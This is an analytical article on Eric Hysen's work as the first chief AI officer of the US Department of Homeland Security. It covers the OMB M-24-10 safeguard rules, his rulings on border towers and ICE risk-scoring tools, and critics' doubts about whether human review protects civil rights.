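# Eric Hysen on AI adoption, civil liberties and security at the US Department of Homeland Security

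## Hysen's role and the rules he worked under

Eric Hysen is an American software engineer who ran information technology at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from February 2021 to January 2025. In September 2023 he also became the department's first chief AI officer, the official who promotes the use of artificial intelligence in an agency and decides which safeguards apply to each use. Hysen argued that DHS should adopt AI quickly and could do so without eroding privacy and civil rights. Critics of surveillance and immigration enforcement disagree with him mainly on two points. They doubt that a tool becomes safe for people's rights because an officer reviews its output before acting, or that the department's disclosures and internal rules restrain what the department does.

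DHS is made up of agencies that do very different work. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) guards the borders and ports of entry. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains and deports people, and investigates crimes such as trafficking and child exploitation. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for work permits and citizenship. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pays out disaster aid, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends federal networks. The Coast Guard and the Secret Service are also part of DHS. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quoted Hysen in March 2024 describing a "260,000-person organization".

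In *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, Hysen (2023) said that DHS deals with more people every day than any other federal agency. The San Ysidro crossing near San Diego alone handles over 40,000 passenger vehicles a day. A model that wrongly flagged one car in a thousand there would put about forty drivers a day under suspicion. The decisions at stake across DHS include searches, detention, deportation and the right to work.

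### From Google to DHS

Hysen's first government job helps explain much of his later optimism about AI. At Google he worked in a Washington group that built civic products, such as a search feature for finding a polling place. In 2014 he tried to recruit Mikey Dickerson, an engineer who had just returned from helping to fix HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website, but Dickerson recruited him instead. Hysen became one of the first members of the US Digital Service, a White House team that brought engineers from industry into federal agencies.

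There he worked on digitizing immigration files at USCIS. The project was already ten years old, and a contractor was building the system to meet thousands of pages of requirements. Hysen told Ted Jou, who profiled him for his high school's alumni in 2025, that the team switched to open-source software and began releasing updates every few days or even hours. By his account, the share of applications that USCIS processed digitally rose from under 10% to over 70% by the end of the Obama administration.

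Hysen also headed the DHS branch of the Digital Service. He left federal service in 2017 and worked in philanthropy, supporting nonprofits focused on immigration and criminal justice reform, and in California's state government. He became chief information officer of DHS on 1 February 2021, after working on the Biden transition team, according to MeriTalk's short biography, *Eric Hysen*. One of his projects as chief information officer was to digitize the paperwork that border agents filled out for each person they picked up. He told Jou that paper files had kept people in custody longer than necessary and kept agents from their main work, and that going digital saved agents over a million hours.

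AI became part of Hysen's job in April 2023, when Secretary of Homeland Security Alejandro Mayorkas created the DHS AI Task Force and made him its co-chair with Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology. The Task Force was to advance the use of AI in the department's missions, and it also wrote the department's first AI policies. The civil rights office led the Task Force's Responsible Use Group, which gave guidance on individual projects and assessed their risks.

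DHS announced two of those policies on 14 September 2023, along with Hysen's appointment as chief AI officer. He remained chief information officer, and testified to the House the same day. After leaving DHS in January 2025, he took a fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley, and later that year joined the software company Salesforce as chief AI and transformation officer. Much like his DHS roles, the new job combined adopting AI with governing it. GovConWire, a news site for government contractors, quoted him as saying he would put AI to work across the company's legal and government teams while "setting the standard for strong governance and ethical innovation".

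### The rules before 2024

The oldest of the rules was Executive Order 13960, which the first Trump administration issued in December 2020. It required most federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. According to DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), the requirement covered non-classified and non-sensitive uses, "to the extent practicable". DHS began publishing in 2022. Its list had 41 entries when Hysen testified in September 2023, and the full count for that year was 67. By December 2024 it held 158 active uses. Some of that growth reflects wider reporting requirements, so the numbers are a poor guide to how fast DHS was adopting AI.

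In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, Congress required DHS to write a policy on AI. In August 2023 Mayorkas signed Policy Statement 139-06, which covers buying and using AI across the department. HSToday, a homeland security news site, quoted its main terms. DHS agencies may acquire and use AI only in line with the Constitution and other law, and only where AI "improves mission effectiveness". They may not build AI systems that support decisions based on the "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, nationality and other listed traits, and they may not use AI for "improper" large-scale surveillance or tracking.

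A flat ban on considering the listed traits would have been unworkable, because nationality is one of them and an immigration agency often has to consider it by law. But the words "inappropriate" and "improper" leave officials to judge which uses of those traits and which surveillance are forbidden. The policy statement was a foundation, to be followed by a framework for assessing risks early in a system's life, a working group to advise the secretary, and a formal directive within twelve months. A separate policy, Directive 026-11 of September 2023, covered face recognition.

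In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required every agency to name a chief AI officer, though DHS already had one. On 28 March 2024 Shalanda Young, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued detailed rules for the whole government in a memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), better known as M-24-10. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to bring their riskier uses of AI into compliance with the rules or end them.

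### How M-24-10 worked

An agency had to check each use of AI against a list of purposes. Any use on the list counted as rights-impacting unless the chief AI officer determined otherwise. A parallel list covered safety. For law enforcement, the list included assessing individuals' risk, identifying suspects, tracking cars over time with license plate readers, biometric identification, monitoring social media and tracking people's location. For immigration, it included risk assessments related to asylum or detention, using biometrics to decide who may cross the border, and forecasting migration. Much of the daily work of CBP and ICE falls into these categories. The government's intelligence branches were exempt from these safeguards, and the memo did not cover AI in national security systems at all. Software that only follows rules written by people did not count as AI.

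M-24-10 defined AI as rights-impacting if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or entity that has a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, liberty, privacy, equal opportunity or access to critical government services. The list of purposes used a looser test, covering AI that agencies use to "control or significantly influence" an outcome, so a tool can meet that test without meeting the definition. For example, an alert might make an officer look at a car, and the officer might then decide what to do based on what a search finds. The alert influenced the outcome, but the search was arguably the basis for the decision.

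Young did not say how much an output must count in a decision to be "a principal basis" for it. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, an analysis on a law and policy website in early 2025, found no further public explanation from OMB or DHS. It interpreted the phrase to mean an important factor, not necessarily the main reason. The word "a" supports that reading. In a separate definition, Young also recognized that AI carries risks even where it "merely informs" a decision or a human oversees it, but the duty to apply safeguards depended on the narrower phrase, "a principal basis."

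Because the two tests differed, the chief AI officer could rebut the presumption. The officer had to consult other officials, write a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, and make the determination personally. The agency had to send OMB a report with the supporting evidence within 30 days, certify each determination every year and, where the law allowed, publish a summary with reasons. The procedure did not require OMB to approve the determination.

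A use that stayed in the rights-impacting category had to meet the minimum practices. Before using the system the agency had to:

- write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the expected benefits, the risks and the quality of the data
- test the system in conditions close to real use
- have someone outside its development review the results
- check whether its accuracy differed between demographic groups
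- consult the communities it affects

The agency was not to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. While the system ran, staff had to monitor it for discrimination and declining performance, review its risks at least once a year, and train its operators to guard against automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The agency also had to identify the decisions that AI must not make without extra human oversight, and give public notice of the system in its inventory.

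Agencies also had to notify people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, and give them a way to have a human reconsider the decision and to opt out of the AI. These duties had qualifiers such as "where practicable" and "consistent with applicable law", and the opt-out did not cover AI used solely for criminal investigations. These are large exceptions for a department that does so much law enforcement work.

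M-24-10 let agencies seek relief from the minimum practices through a waiver or an extension. The chief AI officer could personally waive one or more practices for a particular use of AI, after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver had no fixed end date, but the agency had to recertify it yearly. Only OMB could grant an extension, which gave the agency up to one more year to comply and could not be renewed. The agency had to apply before 15 October 2024, explain why it could not comply, describe how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and submit a plan for full compliance.

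Waivers drew the most public attention. MeriTalk reported that 142 organizations had written to Hysen urging him not to issue any for the tools that concerned them. He issued none. In *AI at DHS*, Hysen (2024) reported that the full review had identified 39 uses that affected safety or rights, 29 of them already deployed. OMB granted extensions for five of the deployed uses. Hysen had also rebutted the presumption for 27 other uses. Rebuttal was by far the more consequential power. A waiver lifts particular requirements, while a successful rebuttal takes a use outside the mandatory safeguards altogether, so the absence of waivers is less reassuring than it first appears.

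### Two jobs in one office

Young's list of duties for a chief AI officer includes removing barriers to AI and "advocating within their agency and to the public" for its benefits, but also overseeing compliance, assessing risks and deciding on waivers. Hysen did both kinds of work. He led a drive to hire 50 AI experts, the "AI Corps", whose first ten members DHS (2024) announced that June. He also had the final say on whether each tool counted as rights-impacting.

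One reason to combine the roles is that an official who runs the department's technology knows the systems and has the standing to get one fixed or switched off. Young also expressly allowed agencies to give the post to their chief information officer. Other officials took part in Hysen's decisions. The senior AI official in each DHS agency made a first determination with lawyers and subject experts, and then the privacy office, the civil rights office and the office of the chief information officer reviewed it. But Hysen ran the last of those three offices and made the final determination. Under M-24-10, a chief AI officer who had not been directly involved in developing a system could even carry out its "independent" evaluation, despite having a stake in the wider success of AI at the agency.

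### Where his views are on record

Hysen's statements are uneven as evidence. His written testimony and his official post survive whole, so a reader can check the qualifications around each claim. His talks survive as recordings or as the sentences that reporters picked out, and reporters slip: HSToday placed in June a Senate hearing that took place on 31 May. Besides the items below there is a published letter. The main statements, in order of date where one is known, are these:

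- 31 May 2023, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on aging computer systems. The joint written statement, Hysen, Armstrong and Oshinnaiye's *Securing the Nation* (2023), survives in full. So does the official transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Securing the Nation* (2023), with his written answers to later questions.
- 14 September 2023, testimony to a House subcommittee on federal uses of AI. Full text, along with the official transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2023).
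- 22 February 2024, conference discussion with Kusnezov. Audio, in three parts, as HSDF The Podcast's *DHS AI Task Force Updates and AI Strategy*.
- 19 March 2024, talk at the CrowdStrike Gov Threat Summit, a cybersecurity conference. Press reports only, from MeriTalk and in FedScoop's *AI transparency creates 'big cultural challenge' for parts of DHS*.
- 16 December 2024, official post on the AI inventory and his rulings under M-24-10. Full text, in an archived copy.
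- 7 January 2025, statement on a guide to generative AI for other public agencies. A short quotation in a press release from DHS (2025).
- Spring 2025, interview with Jou after leaving office. Quotations within a profile.
- Undated, from his time as chief AI officer: a podcast interview, POLITICO Tech's *How AI is changing Homeland Security from the inside out*. Audio.

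## Hysen's case for fast adoption with safeguards

Hysen made his case in parts, to different audiences. His overall argument is roughly that AI already helps catch smugglers and find abused children, so delaying its use does harm. But the public will accept AI in policing and border control only if DHS protects privacy and civil rights from the start. If DHS can adopt AI quickly and protect those rights, it can show other agencies, and even companies, how to do the same. Criminals and hostile states are adopting AI too, so the department has to prepare for that in any case.

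### What AI was already doing

*Testimony of Eric Hysen* (Hysen, 2023), his written statement for the September hearing, describes one car at the San Ysidro crossing. Officers there have less than a minute to assess each vehicle, and drivers, unlike airline passengers, generally send no information ahead. A machine learning model found a suspicious pattern in the car's crossing history in under 1.4 seconds and alerted the officer. The officer considered the alert and sent the car for a closer inspection, where officers found over 75 kilograms of drugs in the rear quarter panels and gas tank and arrested the driver and passenger. In his spoken statement, Hysen said the drugs were nearly 60 kilograms of fentanyl and 16 of methamphetamine. He said that in the past the officer would likely have had no reason to look more closely.

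He also said that referrals from CBP's models had led to 240 seizures so far that year, including thousands of kilograms of cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and fentanyl.

Much of his argument was about officers' time. One extra minute for each of the 40,000 cars that cross at San Ysidro would take officers more than 650 hours every day. CBP was also installing more scanners for cargo and vehicles. If staff had to review every scan, Hysen wrote, either trade would slow dramatically or the government would need a "massive increase in officer hiring and spending". He wanted AI to review the scans first, so that officers could concentrate on the riskier shipments. Along the southwest border, the Border Patrol already had over 200 mobile towers that used computer vision to spot possible threats and pass them to agents. This part of his case is hard to dismiss, because an officer with less than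 a minute per car has to choose which ones to search, and without a model relies on the driver's behavior and a few records.

But Hysen did not say how often officers found nothing after a model referred a car for inspection. If the models prompted 1,000 inspections, 240 seizures would mean that about one in four found something. If they prompted 100,000, the rate would be about one in 400, and officers would have carried out more than 99,000 fruitless inspections. He also did not say how often officers find drugs when they choose cars on their own, which is the rate a model has to beat. The 240 seizures show that the models sometimes work, but not how much they add or how many innocent people they inconvenience.

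His second example was Operation Renewed Hope, in which Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the part of ICE that handles serious crime, investigated online child sexual abuse. The operation identified 311 previously unknown victims, rescued several from active abuse and led to arrests. Investigators used machine learning to enhance old images, which gave them new leads in cases that had gone cold. Hysen also credited the agents and their partners, and called AI "an extra tool". The 311 victims are therefore the total for the whole operation, and he did not say how many the agents would have missed without AI. Even if AI made the difference in only a few cases, that would be a serious benefit.

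In the same part of his testimony, under the heading "heinous crimes", Hysen described an HSI system that searches large amounts of data for patterns. Some of the data comes from phones that courts have ordered people to hand over, and some from "other sources". The system helps ICE enforce "criminal, civil, and administrative laws". Most immigration enforcement is civil, so Hysen's description covers far more than the crimes in the heading.

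The third example was air travel. Hysen had tried Touchless PreCheck in Detroit, where TSA and Delta let passengers check a bag, pass security and board with only a photograph. The system compares a live picture with photos the passenger has already given the government, such as a passport photo. Hysen wrote that thorough testing ensured that the matching was effective and "not biased on any demographic factor", but he gave no error rates. Passengers have to opt in, and can still show an officer their ID instead. That choice makes this the easiest of the three examples to defend. Hysen described no such choice for drivers at San Ysidro, and the civil liberties dispute is mostly about people in their position.

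Hysen expected AI to "transform all parts of our operation". Some of his plans would bring it closer to decisions about individuals. USCIS would use it to speed up simple immigration applications and direct officers' time to riskier ones. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might search investigators' reports for new leads.

### Safeguards as a condition

Hysen promised in the same testimony that DHS would test its AI rigorously and involve its privacy and civil rights offices "from day one". At the CrowdStrike summit in March 2024, he said that people set a much higher bar for AI in law enforcement and national security, and that what DHS must do to earn the public's trust often "runs counter to how law enforcement and security agencies generally tend to operate". FedScoop quoted him as calling this a "big cultural challenge". He said staff had to stop treating privacy,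 civil rights and transparency as things they "tack on" to a technology, and instead consider them at every stage.

An early review of a model like the one at San Ysidro could settle which records the model may use, and testers could check whether it flags some groups of drivers more often than others before any officer relies on it. By the end of development, the department has already spent the money and officers may be waiting for the tool, so reviewers are under more pressure to approve it.

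Hysen also said that DHS should not use new technologies unless it was confident of "doing everything we can, even more than what would be required by law". He said this nine days before M-24-10, when agencies had no detailed government-wide list of safeguards to follow, so a promise only to obey the law would have meant much less.

Taken literally, this condition is demanding, because it would stop a launch whenever officials doubted their own precautions. But it is a test of effort, and a department can do everything it can and still end up with an unsafe tool. It also leaves the department to judge its own confidence. Hysen's 2023 testimony has a similar weakness. Near the start, he promised that the department's AI would be "clearly explainable to the people we serve", but a few pages later he promised this only "to the extent possible". The qualification has a good reason, since publicly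 explaining which crossing patterns look suspicious would also help smugglers. But the same reason could keep an innocent driver from ever learning why officers searched the car.

Hysen argued partly on practical grounds that the department needs the public's permission to use these tools and that safeguards help to earn it. This argument gives officials who care mainly about catching smugglers a reason to protect privacy too, but it would do little to persuade leaders who thought they could do without the public's trust. But Hysen also said that AI carries "real risks" in the department's work, which is a reason for safeguards whatever the public thinks.

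After leaving DHS, Hysen wrote a guide at Berkeley to help governments combine speed with safeguards, *Best Practices in Public-Sector AI Governance*. He compared 66 American public-sector AI policies and interviewed ten officials. By then, according to the abstract posted by The Living Library, federal policy was shifting toward faster adoption and less regulation. MeriTalk reported that Hysen recommends "minimum viable governance", in which agencies start with a few core rules, set stricter requirements for riskier projects, and build automatic checks into purchasing, budgeting and security reviews.

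Although it sounds less strict, this can be consistent with doing everything possible if most projects get a quick check and a few get a thorough one. That depends on sorting the projects correctly, and Hysen had the final say on the sorting at DHS.

The guide is also franker than his testimony about what can go wrong. StateScoop's *States move to formalize AI governance as adoption expands, report finds* quotes its warning that when governments manage AI badly, "the impacts on constituents' lives can be severe". Hysen also warned in the guide of the "subtle, cumulative ways in which AI systems can shape human decision-making". In 2023 he told Congress that CBP's models were "enhancing the judgment and decision-making" of its officers. When Representative Clay Higgins raised the risk at the same hearing that AI might dull officers' instincts, Hysen acknowledged it, but his written testimony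 has no comparable warning.

### Leading by example

At the CrowdStrike summit, Hysen said that DHS wanted to "lead the rest of the Federal government by example". He hoped to influence companies as well. He argued that government had adopted personal computers, the internet, cloud services and mobile phones late, copying what industry had already worked out. With AI, he said, government was "right there with the private sector" (MeriTalk, 2024), and its methods could become a model for others. He also thought that using AI well inside DHS would make the department better at promoting AI safety across the country.

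Hysen predicted that the share of software that involves AI "is going to approach 100 percent". He concluded that appointing a head of AI is not enough, and that an agency also needs good data management, good design and a strong technology office. The summary of his February 2024 discussion with Kusnezov in HSDF The Podcast's *Part 2 of 3* includes a similar point about the importance of data quality, attributed to both men.

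If the prediction is right and nearly all software includes AI, an inventory of AI uses will become a list of nearly all the department's software. It will then be a weaker safeguard, because readers will have trouble finding the entries that matter. Hysen's later advice to match scrutiny to risk is one answer to this problem.

DHS needed staff to do this work. In *Testimony of Eric Hysen*, a statement for a June hearing on the shortage of cybersecurity workers, Hysen (2024) reported that the AI Corps had received over 6,000 applications for its 50 places. Seven members had started and another 19 were in the process of joining. The department had hired 31 by late October, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*.

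DHS had long struggled to hire technical staff and had nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies at the time of the hearing. Hysen admitted that a special hiring system for those jobs had taken too long to launch and had missed its early targets. He expected AI Corps members to look for safety and security problems too, so a shortage of experts limits oversight as well as adoption. DHS had also trained over 5,000 employees, about 2% of its workforce, to use commercial generative AI tools.

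The department's AI roadmap, released the day before the CrowdStrike summit, announced three trials of generative AI. FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects* listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as partners. "We cannot do this alone," Hysen told the New York Times, adding that DHS needed companies to help define responsible use. Working with these companies is a sensible way to get expertise, but they also had an interest in how the government defined responsible use of their products.

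DHS finished testing by October 2024. The three trials and their published results were:

- **USCIS** built an application that creates training materials suited to each new officer's needs. Officers who tried it reviewed it positively, and the agency planned to keep assessing it.
- **HSI** used language models to search and summarize information for investigative leads. It said it would continue to "test and optimize" open-source models for this work.
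- **FEMA** used a language model to help local governments draft hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a community will limit the damage from future disasters. It concluded that it first had to help users understand AI and get feedback from communities.

DHS said the trials had taught it about the tools' "real-life impact" and "their limitations", according to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024). The press coverage gives only general impressions of the results, with no figures for accuracy or time saved. Two of the trials were also low-risk. A poor training exercise or a weak first draft of a disaster plan does not put anyone in detention, though a false lead in a criminal investigation could. Starting with low-risk uses was prudent, but even complete success in them would be weak evidence about tools that help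 decide whom to search or detain.

On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before the change of administration, DHS published its lessons as a playbook for other public agencies. Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025) described it as a follow-up to the roadmap. Government Technology's *DHS Releases Playbook for Public-Sector AI Deployment* listed its seven steps, which include choosing projects that serve the agency's mission, setting up governance, measuring progress and asking users for feedback. The playbook also provides a form for proposing a trial and a sample dashboard for tracking results. Hysen said the aim was to help agencies use AI while "safeguarding the rights and privacy of the individuals they serve".

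The playbook is the most concrete product of Hysen's wish to lead by example. Its audience included state and local officials, who could keep using it even if the new administration took a different approach for federal agencies. His Berkeley guide later found that 43 states had at least some capacity to govern AI, though many of the programs had few staff.

### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

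AI creates two security problems for DHS. People can use it maliciously, for example to produce images of child abuse or to find weaknesses in a computer network. They can also attack the AI systems an agency relies on, for example by corrupting the data a model learns from. Hysen spoke mostly about the first problem.

At the September 2023 hearing, Representative Nick Langworthy of New York asked whether more advanced AI would give criminals more opportunity for crimes such as child exploitation. Hysen replied that DHS was "absolutely" concerned but was also using AI against those crimes, and cited Operation Renewed Hope. Langworthy then asked what the department was doing about increasingly powerful cyberattacks by America's adversaries. Hysen said that Mayorkas had made securing critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, one of the AI Task Force's main objectives. DHS was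 working with CISA on how to help its operators strengthen their defenses and protect "their uses of AI".

Those last words touch on attacks against AI systems, but the systems belonged to infrastructure operators. Across both answers, Hysen named an objective and a partner agency but no specific measure that DHS had taken against AI-powered attacks.

In his 2023 testimony, Hysen said that CISA was working on using AI to find software flaws and cyber threats. In June 2024 he told Congress that DHS needed AI experts partly to "safeguard against its malicious use". He also described cybersecurity as vital at every stage of building software, much as he had said of privacy three months earlier.

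Hysen said very little in public about attacks against the department's own models. As chief information officer, he was responsible for the security of its networks, which helps protect the computers that run the models but does not stop someone from fooling a model. A smuggler who worked out which crossing patterns set off an alert at San Ysidro could switch to cars with ordinary histories, without breaking into any computer. If enough smugglers did this, a model that had led to many seizures one year might lead to far fewer the next, while still flagging innocent drivers.

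Hysen drew the distinction clearly only after he had left DHS. MeriTalk reported that his Berkeley guide takes three categories of risk from CISA's guidance: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how an agency designs or installs its AI. According to StateScoop, the guide tells agencies to assess both kinds of attack and to check routinely for failures that could cause harm or bias.

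Many civil liberties complaints belong in the third category, since a biased or inaccurate model can hurt people without any attacker. But some of the strongest objections to surveillance and immigration enforcement fit none of the three. If an accurate, secure model helps ICE find and deport more people, it is working as its designers intended, and critics who oppose those deportations object to it for that reason.

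## Does human review protect people's rights?

In June 2024, the immigrant rights groups Mijente and Just Futures Law published *Automating Deportation* (Mao, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a detailed case against DHS's use of AI. It argued that software already influences decisions on asylum, citizenship, detention and electronic monitoring, and that the people affected cannot discover or correct the software's mistakes. One of its examples was Asylum Text Analytics, a USCIS tool that searches millions of asylum applications for signs of fraud.

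Documents later released through litigation support the complaint about secrecy. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, reports that USCIS does not tell applicants when the tool has flagged their case. Officers also need special authorization to raise its findings in an interview. Asking the applicant is often the easiest way to clear up a false flag, so this rule weakens human review.

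Mao and colleagues also doubted that reviewers would want to correct the software. They wrote that officials often use AI to justify a policy or political goal, and pointed to heavy pressure inside DHS to restrict asylum. Human review protects people only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the software, and an officer whose superiors want more detentions has little reason to question a tool that recommends them.

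Some of their charges were premature. They listed missing impact assessments and appeal procedures as violations, but agencies had until December to comply with M-24-10's safeguards.

In September 2024, Just Futures Law and about 140 other groups wrote to Secretary Mayorkas, copying Hysen. Their letter, *Cancel DHS Use of AI Technologies for Immigration Enforcement and Adjudication* (2024), asked DHS to cancel or suspend any immigration tool that did not comply by the deadline.

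The groups quoted DHS selectively when they wrote that CBP's surveillance towers contradicted a DHS statement that it would not use AI to enable "surveillance, or tracking of individuals". The department's 2023 policy statement, which Mao and colleagues had quoted more fully, ruled out only "improper systemic, indiscriminate, or large-scale monitoring, surveillance or tracking of individuals". To show a contradiction, the groups would have had to argue that the towers' surveillance was improper. But DHS decides what counts as improper, and it kept the same qualifiers in a later directive, according to FedScoop.

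### Hysen's answer

Hysen answered such criticism by saying that AI informs officers, who make the decisions. At the September 2023 hearing, Representative Higgins, who had worked in law enforcement, compared AI to satellite navigation, which has left many Americans unable to read a map. Hysen replied that DHS used AI as "decision support" and that "our officers are the ones responsible for making law enforcement decisions". Higgins said that was the answer he had hoped for.

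Higgins had asked about officers' judgment, but Hysen's assurance was about their responsibility. People can be responsible for a decision without checking it, like a driver who follows satellite navigation down the wrong road. Craig Martell, then the Defense Department's AI chief, gave a better reason for human review at the same hearing. He said that every model will sometimes be wrong, for example by mistaking a school bus for a truck, so people must be able to correct it.

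Hysen repeated his answer in an October 2024 letter to Just Futures Law, which the Associated Press obtained. *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024) quotes him on the Hurricane Score, ICE's rating of how likely a monitored immigrant is to abscond. He wrote that the score "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance" and instead informs the people who do.

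A DHS spokesperson told the same reporters that the department did not use AI outputs as the "sole basis" for any law enforcement action or denial of benefits. This is a weak assurance because an output can be the main reason for a decision without being the only one. The test in M-24-10 was whether an output was "a principal basis" for a decision.

Paromita Shah, the director of Just Futures Law, objected that immigrants whom ICE scores as flight risks are more likely to stay in detention, where it is harder to prepare a legal defense. DHS says ICE uses the Hurricane Score on people it has already released, so the objection applies more directly to the Risk Classification Assessment, which ICE uses after an arrest.

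### The surveillance towers

In December 2024, Hysen published his rulings on which of the department's AI tools needed M-24-10's safeguards. The AI in CBP's border towers classifies objects detected by the sensors as human or not. Agents review every alert before deciding what to do, so Hysen ruled that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision affecting anyone's rights. He said he would change his assessment if the AI predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts sent out agents without human review.

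Researchers from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected in Just Security that the towers exist to start a series of events that leads to people's detention. An agent who looks at the image can catch a false alert, such as a cactus mistaken for a person. When the alert is correct, the review only confirms that someone is there, and a patrol can set out. Human review therefore does little to address the critics' objections, which apply to correct alerts as well as false ones.

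The groups that wrote to Mayorkas also blamed the towers for deaths, describing a "funnel effect" in which migrants take more dangerous routes to avoid them. They cited a study from January 2019, too early to measure the recent expansion they opposed. But if the towers do have this effect, agents cannot prevent it by reviewing alerts.

The ruling is easier to defend as a reading of M-24-10. The memo's definition concerned decisions about specific people, and an alert that an object is human indicates neither who the person is nor what they have done. Hysen used similar reasoning for a USCIS tool that warns work permit applicants when their photo is too poor to print on the card. Applicants can ignore the warning, and it does not affect the decision on their application.

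Because of the public interest in the towers, Hysen still ordered CBP to apply the safeguards to them by 1 February 2025. But he had left DHS by that deadline, and his successors could drop the order without breaking the memo, because under his ruling the memo did not require the safeguards there.

Human review is a much weaker reason to exempt a tool when the reviewer cannot spot its mistakes. ICE uses AI to translate and extract information from emails and phones. According to Just Security, DHS ruled that these tools did not affect rights because a human reviews the output. But an agent who can recognize a person in a photograph still cannot tell that a translation is wrong if they do not speak the language.

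The Brennan Center researchers also criticized the "principal basis" test. Immigration officers often combine many sources, so any one tool's output may not look like a principal basis for their decisions. An agency that gathers more data about each person could therefore have fewer tools that need safeguards. The researchers wanted basic safeguards for every AI system. That would use up testers' time on tools that can do little harm, such as the photo checker, but the researchers are right that the test misses important tools.

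The dispute has outlasted M-24-10 because current White House rules use the same phrase. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that DHS had relied on that phrase to downgrade a tool that uses face recognition to detect visa fraud.

### The Hurricane Score

Officers also review the Hurricane Score, but Hysen ruled it rights-impacting because it is one of many factors that inform their decisions. So even by his reasoning, human review alone does not take a tool out of that category. The difference may be that the score is a prediction about a particular person, like the smuggling prediction that would have changed his view of the towers.

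ICE supervises nearly 200,000 people outside detention, using GPS trackers and a phone app, and officers periodically review whether each person's supervision should be stricter or looser. DHS's *Hurricane Score* (2025), an entry in its AI inventory, describes a model used in these reviews. An officer or analyst entered details of the case, and the model, trained on inactive cases, returned a score from 1 to 5. DHS acknowledged that a wrong score could lead to supervision that was too strict or too lenient, and said officers guarded against this by treating the score as one of many factors. It also said that law, operational limits or government-wide guidance ruled out an individual appeal, which left people dependent on ICE staff to notice a wrong score.

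Hysen's team found that ICE had not tested the score enough for bias. ICE had used it since February 2019, so officers had reviewed its output for more than five years without enough testing. The team worked with ICE to compare scores with who had absconded, and checked that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. Hysen concluded that the score showed no demographic bias and met all the requirements, and said ICE would keep testing it. This is good evidence that his reviews could find a fault and get an agency to act on it.

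The result itself is harder to judge, because Hysen gave no figures and equal accuracy can hide unequal errors. The following example is invented. A model predicts who will abscond in two groups of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who abscond | 10 | 40 |
| Absconders the model flags | 8 | 24 |
| Compliant people the model flags | 18 of 90 (20%) | 4 of 60 (about 7%) |
| Correct predictions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

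The model is 80% accurate in both groups, but a compliant person in group A is three times as likely to be falsely flagged as one in group B. Of the 26 people it flags in group A, 18 would have complied, compared with 4 of the 28 it flags in group B. An officer who reads one file at a time would struggle to notice this pattern, so testing is needed to find it.

Testers also have to decide what to test. *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, explains that a model generally cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once when groups differ in how often the predicted event happens. Someone has to choose which errors matter most and, with a five-point score, which scores count as a prediction that a person will abscond. Hysen's published account does not show which error rates DHS compared. Just Security added that the bias test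 did not address other risks in the inventory, such as high scores for people unlikely to abscond and training data that did not represent the people ICE was scoring.

Another problem Mackler identified was that the model took into account how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. Suppose an officer puts someone on strict monitoring out of caution. At the next review, the strict monitoring raises the person's risk score even though they have done nothing new, and the officer takes the higher score as a reason to continue or tighten the monitoring.

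The level of monitoring may still help to predict who will abscond, since officers presumably watch riskier people more closely. But the score then partly reflects officers' earlier judgments, and an officer who treats it as independent evidence counts the same suspicion twice. Comparing accuracy between age groups or nationalities would not necessarily reveal this. Officers could correct for it only if they knew that the model used the level of monitoring.

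ICE had retired the score by July 2026, according to FedScoop, which reported no official reason.

### The Risk Classification Assessment

After arresting someone for an immigration violation, ICE uses the Risk Classification Assessment to judge whether the person is dangerous or likely to flee. The tool uses the person's criminal history, community ties and special vulnerabilities to recommend certain detention decisions. An officer then makes the decision, and a supervisor reviews it.

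Hysen ruled that this tool was not AI, because it only applies rules that people wrote and does not learn from data. M-24-10 expressly excluded such systems, so on his description the ruling was correct. But the result is strange, because a tool that makes recommendations about detention was exempt from the memo's safeguards, while the Hurricane Score, which by his account does not suggest detention decisions, had to meet them. Hysen noted that the department's other policies on technology, privacy and civil rights still applied to the exempt tool.

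Rules written by people can also do harm. The groups that wrote to Mayorkas cited lawsuits alleging that ICE had secretly modified the tool during the first Trump administration to increase detention. Belsher, a lawyer in a 2020 lawsuit over the tool, told The Intercept (2020) that people had no access to a lawyer during ICE's first custody decision and could not submit evidence. ICE did not show them the risk level the tool gave them. If ICE did change the rules, this could have affected every later recommendation, and an officer reviewing a single case would have been unlikely to notice.

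### Do reviewers correct the machine?

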